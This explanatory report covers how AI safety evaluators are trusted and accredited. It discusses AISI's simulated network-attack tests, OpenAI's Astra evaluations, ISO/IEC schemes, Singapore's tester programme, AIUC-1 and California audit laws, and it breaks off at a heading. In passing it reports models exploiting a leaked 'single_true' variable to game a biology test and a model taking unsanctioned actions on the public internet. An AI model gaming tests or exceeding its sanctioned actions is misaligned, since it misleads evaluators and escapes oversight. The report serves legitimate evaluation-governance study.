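# Governing AI safety evaluation methods: accredited evaluators and open, peer-reviewed protocols

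## What has to be trusted when an AI system is tested for safety

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Any organisation that runs one is an evaluator, including AI companies that test their own models and the government institutes, non-profit groups and commercial firms that test them from outside. Regulators, business customers and the AI companies use the results to decide whether a model may go on sale, who may use it and what protections it needs. Most of them cannot repeat the test, so they need another reason to trust it. One is accreditation, in which an authoritative body examines evaluators and formally recognises the competent ones. The other is openness, in which evaluators publish their protocols (the written methods for tasks, set-up, scoring and interpreting results) so that experts can criticise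 them and anyone with the means can run them again.

The choice became pressing in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk, a level no earlier model had reached. Four weeks later, after a run of incidents in which AI systems acted outside their instructions, executives of six large AI and chip companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". American legislators had also begun writing such evaluators into law. Yet evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said their field has no common standards for how they work with AI companies or what their reports must contain. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, had four business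 days to test Astra before release. According to a voluntary industry standard, evaluators often need 20 or more.

### One test from start to finish

In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, could take over a company's computer network without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the set-up and the results.

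An evaluator first has to spell out who might do harm, how they would do it, and which of the model's abilities would make it easier. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls this step risk modelling and treats it as necessary for drawing any conclusion about danger from a score.

The tasks used in the test also have to be trusted. AISI had long used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests one skill, but a real intrusion involves dozens of linked steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

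The evaluator then tries to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. It may reword the instructions, supply software tools, train the model further on similar tasks, or bypass the safeguards that make it refuse. In AISI's test, the model had explicit orders to attack, access to the network, and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, where a token is a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Performance was still rising at that limit, so the researchers expected a higher limit to produce a better score.

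The score was the number of steps completed. Over ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack three times. The next best model averaged 16 steps. AISI concluded only that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could successfully attack a well-defended network.

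A score bears on a decision through a threshold, a level of ability at which some action follows. AISI wants eventually to define in advance which results count as crossing each threshold. Companies already set thresholds for their own models. Under the rules described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
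- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

"Hardened" here means fitted with extra protections. OpenAI concluded from public and private benchmarks and expert-led trials that Astra qualified. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, added monitoring that can halt a task, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

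That decision cannot be calculated from the scores, because someone has to judge what counts as "many" and "hardened" and how to treat missing evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had reached its lower "High" level, but it applied that level's safeguards because it could not rule this out.

### The tester, the method and the run

Anyone who relies on AISI's figure of three completions in ten is trusting the people at AISI, the design of The Last Ones, and the running of those ten attempts, any of which could fail on its own.

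The tester has to be competent and honest. Competence matters most in elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, because a poor attempt can give a dangerous model the same low score as a harmless one. AISI caps a separate set of shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that the capped results understate what the models can do. A less candid evaluator could present the same results as the models' full ability, and few outsiders would know.

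Even a good tester can get a misleading answer from an unsound method. One weakness is testing on networks without defenders, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for active defenders in offensive cyber tests generally. Another is that the model may have memorised the answers. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and the model scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, warns that prior exposure may have inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different documented flaw, and broke in through that one. OpenAI then built a new set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

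Two competent testers can also get different results because they use different methods. The security firm Irregular tested Astra externally and measured a 100% average success rate in network attack simulation, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Supervised by OpenAI's own experts, Astra used up to 64 subordinate agents to break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two findings may well be compatible, since two evaluators need not mean the same thing by "hardened", but OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on what the word means.

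Readers also have to trust that each test was set up and run correctly. Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the product's normal protections. They had the model adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a biology test, Astra was not supposed to know how many of five candidate proteins were correct, but a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true", and some interim versions of the model worked out the number from it. OpenAI also revised Astra's published scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because of a misconfiguration. Containment can also fail. OpenAI disclosed that during one AISI exercise, its model GPT-5.6 Sol took actions on the public internet that the institute considered unsanctioned.

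Chance affects the results even when the equipment works. Three successes in ten independent attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, using the usual 95% interval for small samples. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The interval for that result is about 31% to 83%, which overlaps the first, so the higher count alone is weak evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence because no model had solved that network before.

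Accreditation provides evidence mainly about the tester, and open review mainly about the method, so neither is enough to establish that a given run was correct. An accredited laboratory can load the wrong browser build, and one bad line in a configuration file can spoil a test that follows a widely admired protocol. Both regimes help a little, since an accrediting body can insist on records and internal checks, and an open protocol lets a second team repeat the work if the developer gives it the same version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check the developer's own work and may include replicating its tests, from robustness assessments, which examine the same safety claims by different methods. Replication is the appropriate response to doubt about a specific number, but a different method is better when the doubt concerns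 the test itself.

### Accreditation, certification, licensing and registration

Accreditation is formal recognition by an authoritative body that an organisation is competent to do specified tests or assessments. It covers only those tasks, so accreditation for cyber tests would not extend to virology. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or person meets a standard. In strict usage, an accredited evaluator might certify a model. A licence is legal permission to act as an evaluator. Registration only puts the evaluator on an official list, with any duties the law attaches, and does not necessarily mean that anyone has examined the evaluator's competence.

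Everyday usage often doesn't distinguish certification from accreditation, so a "certified evaluator" is often an accredited one. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend that national authorities "certify or accredit" outside evaluators, without separating the two. American proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs) use a wider range of terms. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the federal FRONTIER Act would require developers to retain licensed IVOs, California's SB 813 relies on a private body accredited by the state attorney general, and a Connecticut pilot lets a state department approve up to five IVOs whose certification would help a company in court. The label alone is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly an evaluator has been checked, and a reader has to find out who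 examined the evaluator and against what standard.

### The case for each regime

Supporters of accreditation begin with the problem that some buyers and officials cannot tell a good evaluator from a bad one. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, the group that backed the California bill, presents AI evaluation as a new discipline in which knowledge of the setting matters as much as engineering skill, because the same model carries different risks for adults and children. If so, a general reputation for technical ability is a weak guide, and somebody has to check competence field by field. Tlaie and Farrell add that tests of a model's outputs alone miss latent dangers, and that evaluators need controlled access to its internal workings, which a company can hardly give to everyone.

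Tlaie and Farrell respond to the objection that too few qualified evaluators exist by arguing that early decisions about auditing shape an industry's norms, and that delay lets opaque practices become established. A piece in Fortune (2026) in favour of the FRONTIER Act goes further, arguing that a legal requirement for independent verification would create the missing profession by drawing in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Most of the expertise is currently inside the companies that build the models.

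Advocates of open protocols answer that the public must still take a credentialed evaluator's result on faith. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that confidential White House reviews of AI models give no real assurance to people worried about safety, and that observers may suspect favouritism whether a model is approved or refused. Publishing a test also lets outsiders fix it. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser code, could not accurately establish whether a submission had hit the intended flaw. OpenAI wrote a better procedure and sent it to the maintainer. Had the grader been secret, the fault could have remained. For network attacks, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of simulated networks, concludes that open testing is "becoming necessary" to observe new offensive abilities under realistic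 and reproducible conditions.

The cases for openness and accreditation each have a weakness. Cato itself accepts that details useful to an attacker should stay confidential, so testing cannot be fully open where the danger is greatest. Accreditors need some agreement on what competent testing looks like before they can judge evaluators. AISI wrote in its early essay that the science was too young for independent evaluations to serve as a "certification" that a system is safe, and in 2026 Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that evaluations were getting less accurate as the systems grew more complex. AISI was writing about certifying systems, but an immature science also makes it harder to accredit evaluators.

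### Rigidity, validity and responsiveness

Rigidity is how hard it is to change a test method, counting the money, delay, approvals and lost comparisons with older results. OpenAI retired two of its cyber tests with the Astra release because recent models had come close to the top score, and it needed nobody's permission to do so. Some rigidity is worthwhile, however. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap, even though it knows the cap understates ability, because changing it would make new results hard to compare with the earlier trend.

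Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test result, so it depends on both the test and the conclusion. The original version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. Its failure therefore doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Reliability is the degree to which repeated runs, or different evaluators, get the same result. A reliable test can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, and memory may explain part of that consistency.

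Responsiveness is the time from a new risk to a usable test. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80% reliability. At the faster rate, if a test takes a year to design and approve, models will by then be able to complete tasks roughly six times as long as when work on the test began. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend and succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite, so the institute started building harder ones.

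## How an evaluator is accredited

Medical laboratories, food-testing laboratories and firms that certify factories have applied for accreditation for decades. In Britain they apply to the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and in the United States to one of several bodies, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). These bodies follow standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. An AI evaluator can follow the same procedure. Two newer schemes, one in Singapore and one run by an American start-up, accredit firms specifically to assess AI products. Both differ from the ISO/IEC model.

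### The standard for each role

The standard that applies depends on what an organisation does.

| Role | Standard | Work in an AI setting |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Assesses and recognises the organisations below |
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Runs a model through a test and reports the result |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examines a particular system and judges whether it meets requirements |
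| Product certification body | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifies that an AI product meets a standard |
| Management-system certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Certifies how a company manages its AI work |
| Body that certifies individuals | ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifies that a person is a qualified auditor |
| Organiser of proficiency tests | ISO/IEC 17043 | Compares laboratories' results on the same test |

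The current editions of ISO/IEC 17011 and 17025 date from 2017. The 2012 editions of ISO/IEC 17020 and 17065 remained current for more than a decade, but a revised draft of 17020 was in circulation in 2025, so an applicant should ask the accreditation body which edition it applies.

An evaluator that runs tasks and reports scores is closest to a testing laboratory. Under ISO/IEC 17025, it must show that its staff are competent and its methods suitable, evaluate the uncertainty of its results, and keep records that would let someone else reconstruct the test. A team of experts that attacks a product by hand and then gives an opinion on its defences is closer to an inspection body, because its result depends more on professional judgement.

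### From scope to suspension

Suppose a firm wants accreditation to run simulated network attacks like the one AISI used on Mythos Preview. It first defines its scope, the list of tests for which it wants recognition. The scope must be narrow enough for an assessor to check the firm's competence in all of it. It might cover attacks by AI agents on simulated corporate networks without active defenders, scored by steps completed, under a named version of a protocol. "AI safety testing" would be too broad.

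ISO/IEC 17011 also allows a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change its methods within an area where the accreditation body has confirmed its competence. AI evaluators will probably need one, because a scope limited to a fixed set of tasks stops being useful once models reach the top score. Under a flexible scope, assessors have to examine how the evaluator designs and checks new tests, as well as how it runs existing ones.

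The application sets out the firm's ownership, sites, staff, methods and proposed scope. Before accepting it, the accreditation body has to consider whether it has assessors who understand this kind of test. The assessors then review the protocols, the evidence that each method works, staff training records, conflict-of-interest rules and some past reports. Serious gaps in these documents can stop the process before a site visit.

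In a witnessed assessment, the assessors watch the firm's staff do the work. For an AI test, they would want to see staff confirm the model version, check the target software, start the runs, read the logs and deal with an odd result. They could not tell from documents alone whether staff would notice a mistake like the wrong browser build in OpenAI's test of Astra. The assessors could not watch all of an attack that lasts more than a day, so they would have to watch the set-up and scoring and sample the logs in between.

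The accreditation body also looks at how the firm's results compare with those of other laboratories. ISO/IEC 17025 requires such comparisons where they are available and appropriate. They are usually proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and the organiser scores each against a reference value.

People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit the firm. They can grant all or part of the scope, or refuse until the firm corrects its faults, and the firm can appeal. The accreditation body publishes the scope it has granted, which a buyer should read before the firm's marketing.

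After accrediting an evaluator, the accreditation body continues to monitor it. Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation cycle can last up to five years, with an assessment of at least a sample of the scope every two years. That is slow for AI, because at the faster of AISI's two doubling rates, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become about 34 times as long in two years. An accreditation body can visit more often and should do so for AI evaluators.

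If a firm leaves faults uncorrected, loses the staff its competence depended on, or keeps failing proficiency tests, the accreditation body can suspend all or part of its accreditation. The firm must then stop presenting the affected tests as accredited. If it does not fix the problems, the body can reduce the scope of its accreditation or withdraw it. Clients need to know which of the firm's earlier results relied on the faulty work, though suspension or withdrawal does not by itself make those results wrong.

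### A worked proficiency test

Several laboratories run the same model on the same test. The organiser has set a reference score of 41% and accepts a standard deviation of 4 percentage points among competent laboratories. One laboratory reports 53%. Its z-score is the distance from the reference divided by the accepted standard deviation:

z = (53 − 41) / 4 = 3

A z-score is usually considered acceptable if it is within 2 of zero, a warning if it is between 2 and 3 away, and a reason to investigate if it is 3 or more away. If competent laboratories' scores were normally distributed around the reference with a standard deviation of 4 points, only about one in 370 would differ from it by 12 points or more.

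The comparison is meaningful only if the organiser has fixed everything else that could move the score:

- **Model version.** All the laboratories need the same checkpoint with the same safeguards switched on or off. A developer can update a model behind an unchanged name, so the organiser needs an identifier for the exact version.
- **Prompts and tools.** Different instructions, or a better program for managing the model's commands, can raise the score without any change in the model.
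- **Compute budget.** A laboratory that allows fewer tokens per attempt than the others will probably report a lower score for the same model.
- **Number of runs.** The organiser must also say whether the score is an average over attempts or the best of several.
- **Scoring.** If another AI model grades the answers, its version and instructions have to be the same everywhere.

If every attempt is independent and has a 41% chance of success, the success rate a laboratory measures from 100 attempts has a standard error of about 4.9 points, which is larger than the 4 points allowed. Roughly one competent laboratory in ten would then get a warning or worse through chance alone. With 1,000 attempts, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points.

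The reference score is uncertain too. ISO 13528, the standard on the statistics of proficiency testing, advises keeping that uncertainty below 0.3 of the accepted standard deviation. Here the limit is 1.2 points, which would take about 1,700 attempts. If the reference score is less certain than that, the organiser can add its uncertainty to the denominator. With an uncertainty of 2 points, the result becomes 12/√(4² + 2²), or about 2.7, and the laboratory gets a warning instead.

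A laboratory can get a z-score of 3 because it drew more ability out of the model than the others did, rather than because it made a mistake. If the organiser used the participants' average as the reference, and most of them were poor at elicitation, the best laboratory would be investigated. Fixing the prompts and tools removes this problem, but the exercise then tests only whether laboratories can follow instructions. To test elicitation, an accreditor would need a separate exercise in which laboratories choose their own methods within the same budget and try to reach the highest score they can without cheating. Close agreement in either exercise would be evidence of reliability but not of validity.

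### Certifying a company's management is different from testing its model

Most of the ISO/IEC accreditation now available in AI concerns management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and improvements. A certification body audits the organisation against these requirements, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* directs applicants to its usual procedure under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. ANAB granted its first accreditation for this work in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an American accounting firm that received its own accreditation in May 2025. UKAS ran a pilot and gave its first accreditation to BSI, the British standards company, which announced it in November 2025 (BSI, 2025).

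ISO/IEC (2025) added rules specific to AI in ISO/IEC 42006, released on 7 July. According to AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*, they cover auditors' competence and impartiality, audit length and the audit process. An accreditor can use them to question a certification body that sends a general management auditor to an AI company for a day. Meeting these rules doesn't qualify a certification body to run a cyber test on a model.

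A company could therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if its model failed every safety test, provided that the company managed its AI work as the standard requires. BSI sells certification and testing separately. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes a test for finished applications, such as chatbots, that was launched in October 2026. The test can measure how well a product performs on correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity, but even a good result would be little evidence of whether the underlying model could help someone attack a network.

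Others have tried to raise the quality of individual auditors. ForHumanity's *IAAIS Audit Manual v1.5* (2023), an early attempt to turn AI auditing into a profession, covers audit evidence, documentation and appeals, and has a chapter on accreditation, licensing and professional ethics for auditors. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) addresses the wider market, including the obstacles to trustworthy outside assurance and possible interventions to improve it. Individuals can already earn PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* credential, which, like the company certificate, concerns management. It requires an exam, five years of work experience, including two in AI management systems, and 300 hours of auditing such systems.

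### Singapore's accreditation programme

Singapore's programme accredits firms that do technical testing. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) in May 2026. It planned to open the programme by the end of September, but opened it on 14 October. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

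The programme grew out of a trial, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which paired companies using AI with firms that could test it. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the trial had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors by May. Like the trial, AI TAP deals with applications built on generative AI, such as a hospital's chatbot or a bank's assistant, so it gives no direct evidence that a firm could test a new frontier model for dangerous cyber or biological abilities.

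To qualify for the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a company must offer testing as a service, not just sell a testing product. The foundation checks the specific testing services the company claims to provide against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit for testing applications based on large language models. It also checks the company's track record, finances, commitment to doing business in Singapore and readiness to take on work, and whether its declared business matches what it can do. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the company must reapply under the criteria in force at that time.

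The Starter Kit provides the technical standard, covering five main risks, the kinds of test suited to each, and ways to interpret the results (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, The Straits Times, 2026). Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, told the newspaper that many testing firms may simply run public datasets or generic attack prompts against a client's system, and that proper testing has to fit the application's tools, data and likely attackers. Vulcan has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound, so an accreditor must assess whether a firm can design tests as well as run them. On the day the programme opened, IMDA released a second kit for AI agents, which are systems that take actions with little supervision. Under this kit, evaluators examine what the agent did throughout a task, because an agent can reach the right outcome by exceeding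 its permissions.

The foundation states plainly that its accreditation recognises a firm's competence within a documented scope and does not guarantee the safety of the systems the firm tests. The assessment does not cover emergent risks, differences in deployment, problems that arise from connecting third-party systems, or changes to a system after its test. A buyer who wants those covered has to arrange further work.

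Unlike the ISO/IEC procedure, the published criteria mention neither a witnessed test nor a proficiency test. Without these, the rigour of accreditation depends heavily on how closely the foundation examines the evidence that firms submit. The foundation also wants to build a local industry and offers accredited firms introductions to customers, which gives it a reason to admit applicants even though it charges them nothing. The yearly renewal is a strength, but the programme had been open for only a few weeks by early November, so no firm had yet had to renew.

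### AIUC-1 and the company behind it

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also sells insurance for these agents. It has more than 50 controls, grouped under security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and other outside groups helped AIUC write it. A company that passes receives a certificate for a particular agent or group of agents.

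Accounting and security firms carry out the audits, and AIUC accredits them. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited firm in February. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, which meant a witnessed audit was under way but not finished. It then audited Cresta, which makes AI for customer service, while AIUC observed. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. A buyer with a report from a provisionally accredited auditor would want to know whether AIUC had observed and accepted that audit.

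The auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC performs the technical tests, which include thousands of prompts designed to make the agent misbehave, and issues the certificate. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, assigns responsibility for the tests to the auditor in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), but Schellman and Sensiba both assign it to AIUC in their announcements. BSI's role is narrower still, because its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers only the "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Accreditation under AIUC-1 is therefore evidence that a firm can audit, but only weak evidence that it can test an agent's behaviour.

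The process typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. It starts with choosing which agents to assess, and AIUC then works with the client to find gaps in its evidence and safeguards. A certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every quarter.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. He also cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

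Some of this combination is ordinary under ISO/IEC rules, which let a product certification body own the scheme it certifies against and do its own testing if the testing meets the relevant requirements. A certification body may also hire outside firms for part of an assessment, but it must then check that they are competent. Much of what AIUC calls accreditation resembles that check. In the ISO/IEC system, however, a separate accreditation body would assess the certification body, and ISO/IEC 17011 forbids accreditation bodies from providing the testing or certification services they accredit. AIUC-1 has no such outside body. An auditor who thought AIUC's tests were poor would have to say so to the company whose accreditation it depends on.

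AIUC's help with closing gaps also raises a problem under ISO/IEC 17065, which bars a certification body from consulting on products it certifies because it would later be judging its own advice. The rule allows a certification body to point out a missing safeguard but not to design it.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance discourages careless certification, because the company loses money if certified agents cause losses. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". The argument has some force, since a rating agency in 2007 had no such stake. But according to Mindgard, a partner insurer pays the claims while AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on how large the losses are. Buying the insurance is also optional, and AIUC loses nothing directly when an uninsured agent fails or when a policy excludes the harm. AIUC therefore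 has some incentive to certify carefully, but less than an insurer that pays its own claims.

*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in October 2026 to offer an assurance certification. The AICPA governs the widely used SOC 2 reports on companies' data controls and has experience supervising auditors, but the partnership does not by itself put AIUC's testing under independent assessment. The more direct remedy would be for a body such as ANAB to assess AIUC against ISO/IEC 17065 and its test team against ISO/IEC 17025.

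### How accreditation goes wrong

A certificate's scope is too broad to check if it covers "AI safety" or "the agent" without naming a model version, tools or data. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to submit, and the certified agent may not be the one a customer will use. Buyers should compare the two before reading any results.

Paper compliance is harder to spot because the paperwork is often good. The warning sign is a file with many policies but few logs or records of failed attempts and how staff responded. Zeltser and Mindgard disagree about whether documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety controls. A buyer can check whether a particular agent's controls were met with documents alone by asking for the test record behind each one.

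A shortage of qualified assessors can undermine a scheme even when its rules are sound. BSI reports that the AI market has too few qualified auditors and that many of the hundreds of British firms selling AI assurance also develop AI, which raises doubts about their independence. According to ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, the work requires skills ranging from AI engineering to law and knowledge of the client's industry, and few people have all of them. The shortage leads to long queues and to assessment teams whose members have audited many management systems but never run a model test. In a small field, the same firms also take on several roles. Fieldguide (2026) announced that its AI agents had passed AIUC-1 and that its platform supports AIUC-1 audits, so a company certified under the standard also supplies tools to its auditors.

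Sometimes a firm has a genuine accreditation, but for different work. When Schellman announced that it had become an AIUC-1 auditor, it also mentioned its ANAB accreditation, which covers ISO/IEC 42001 and gives no assurance about its AIUC-1 work. The accrediting body's register is a better guide than a logo because it lists the standard and scope of the accreditation.

A certificate can also remain valid after the system it describes has changed. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are meant to prevent this, but Mindgard found no published procedure for handling an agent that fails one. Customers should ask for the latest quarterly result and the version of the agent tested.

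Finally, a scheme may never penalise anyone. A vendor that can choose its auditor has some reason to prefer a lenient one, and only the accreditor can penalise auditors for leniency. If a scheme's public record shows no refusals, reductions or suspensions after several years, either every applicant was excellent or the accreditor wasn't checking carefully.

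## Laws that decide who may evaluate

Every scheme described so far is voluntary, so a firm with no accreditation can still sell AI safety tests. A law can forbid unqualified evaluators to work or require developers to hire qualified ones. In September 2026, California enacted two laws that partly restrict who may work as an evaluator but do not require developers to hire qualified evaluators. The Illinois legislature had passed an annual audit requirement in May, with no state licence for the auditors. Proposals in Congress and from California's governor would license evaluators and require developers to use licensed ones. In the European Union, a code of practice commits developers to choosing evaluators who meet stated conditions.

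| Law or proposal | Who admits evaluators | What they examine | Must developers use one? | Who receives the findings | How an evaluator loses its status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | A state agency registers auditors that file the required information | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | No | The audited company | Removal for a violation, after notice and a chance to fix or contest it |
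| California SB 813 (enacted) | The same agency designates auditors with demonstrated expertise | Risks of an AI system or model | No | Not specified; the state gets a yearly report on methods | Suspension or termination by the agency |
| California recommendations, November 2026 | The state licenses them | Whether models meet state safety standards | Yes | State regulators, unredacted | Loss of licence for weak independence or expertise |
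| Illinois SB 315 | The developer chooses | Whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework | Yes, every year | The developer and two state offices; the public sees a summary | No state licence to lose |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | A federal center licenses them | Compliance, and whether the developer's framework is adequate | Yes, twice a year | The federal center; the public sees aggregate findings | Suspension or revocation |
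| EU code of practice | The developer chooses, using stated conditions | Systemic risks of a model | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The EU's AI Office | No formal status to lose |

### California's two laws

The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that attacks a model to test its capabilities, and gives no opinion on legal compliance, would probably fall outside the definition.

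An auditor that registers must list the laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds and the standards it applies. It must also give the basis for any claim that its protocols are accurate, reliable or valid, although it may black out trade secrets. The law does not require the agency to check any of this before issuing a registration number, and the agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must include the number in their advertisements, but buyers can infer from it only that the auditor has filed the required information.

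The law places duties on auditors once they register. They may not audit their own work or take on a client in which they have a financial interest that would impair their judgment. Nobody who held a responsible job in the audited area of the company during the past 12 months may work on the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from accepting a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them only while the audit is under way, so they can accept one as soon as it ends.

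The auditor gives its report to the company it audited and does not have to send it to the state or publish it. The report must describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. This information would be valuable to outsiders if the company shared the report. The agency will hear of poor work mainly through complaints, which any member of the public can file. The law protects the auditor's own employees if they file one. Auditors must keep their supporting records for ten years. A violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the state attorney general.

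Unlike other evaluators, a licensed accounting firm counts as meeting the law's independence and competence rules if it follows its own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against it. This avoids double regulation, but those standards were written for checking management's claims against evidence. They require competence in general terms, so a firm could meet them without ever having tested a model.

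The register could also be expensive. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted law lets the agency charge annual fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 25 auditors registered and their fees covered the estimated cost, each would pay $200,000 to $400,000 a year. Small non-profit evaluators could not afford that, though large accounting firms could. More registrants or a subsidy from the state's general budget would lower the fee.

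SB 813, whose enacted text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how it will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess risks and explain its methods, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from that company if payment does not depend on the result.

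The law requires the agency to "consider" these criteria and draw on existing standards, so the agency could demand ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and a witnessed test, or it could accept a well-written application. It must hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation that cover misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, failure to follow standards, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity, and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is especially important because an evaluator that tests offensive cyber abilities may hold working attacks and privileged access to a model.

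Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any change in governance or funding that affects its independence. The report need not include the IVO's findings about any model. Under the law, no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to operate in California. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Connecticut's pilot gives more legal help to companies that obtain a certificate.

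The definitions leave unclear whether a laboratory that only tests models can register as an IVO. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", meaning someone who conducts covered audits, but under another clause an IVO need not audit legal compliance to register. On a sensible reading, a laboratory like this should be able to qualify, but the agency will have to settle the point before such laboratories can rely on it.

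### Auditing a framework and testing a model

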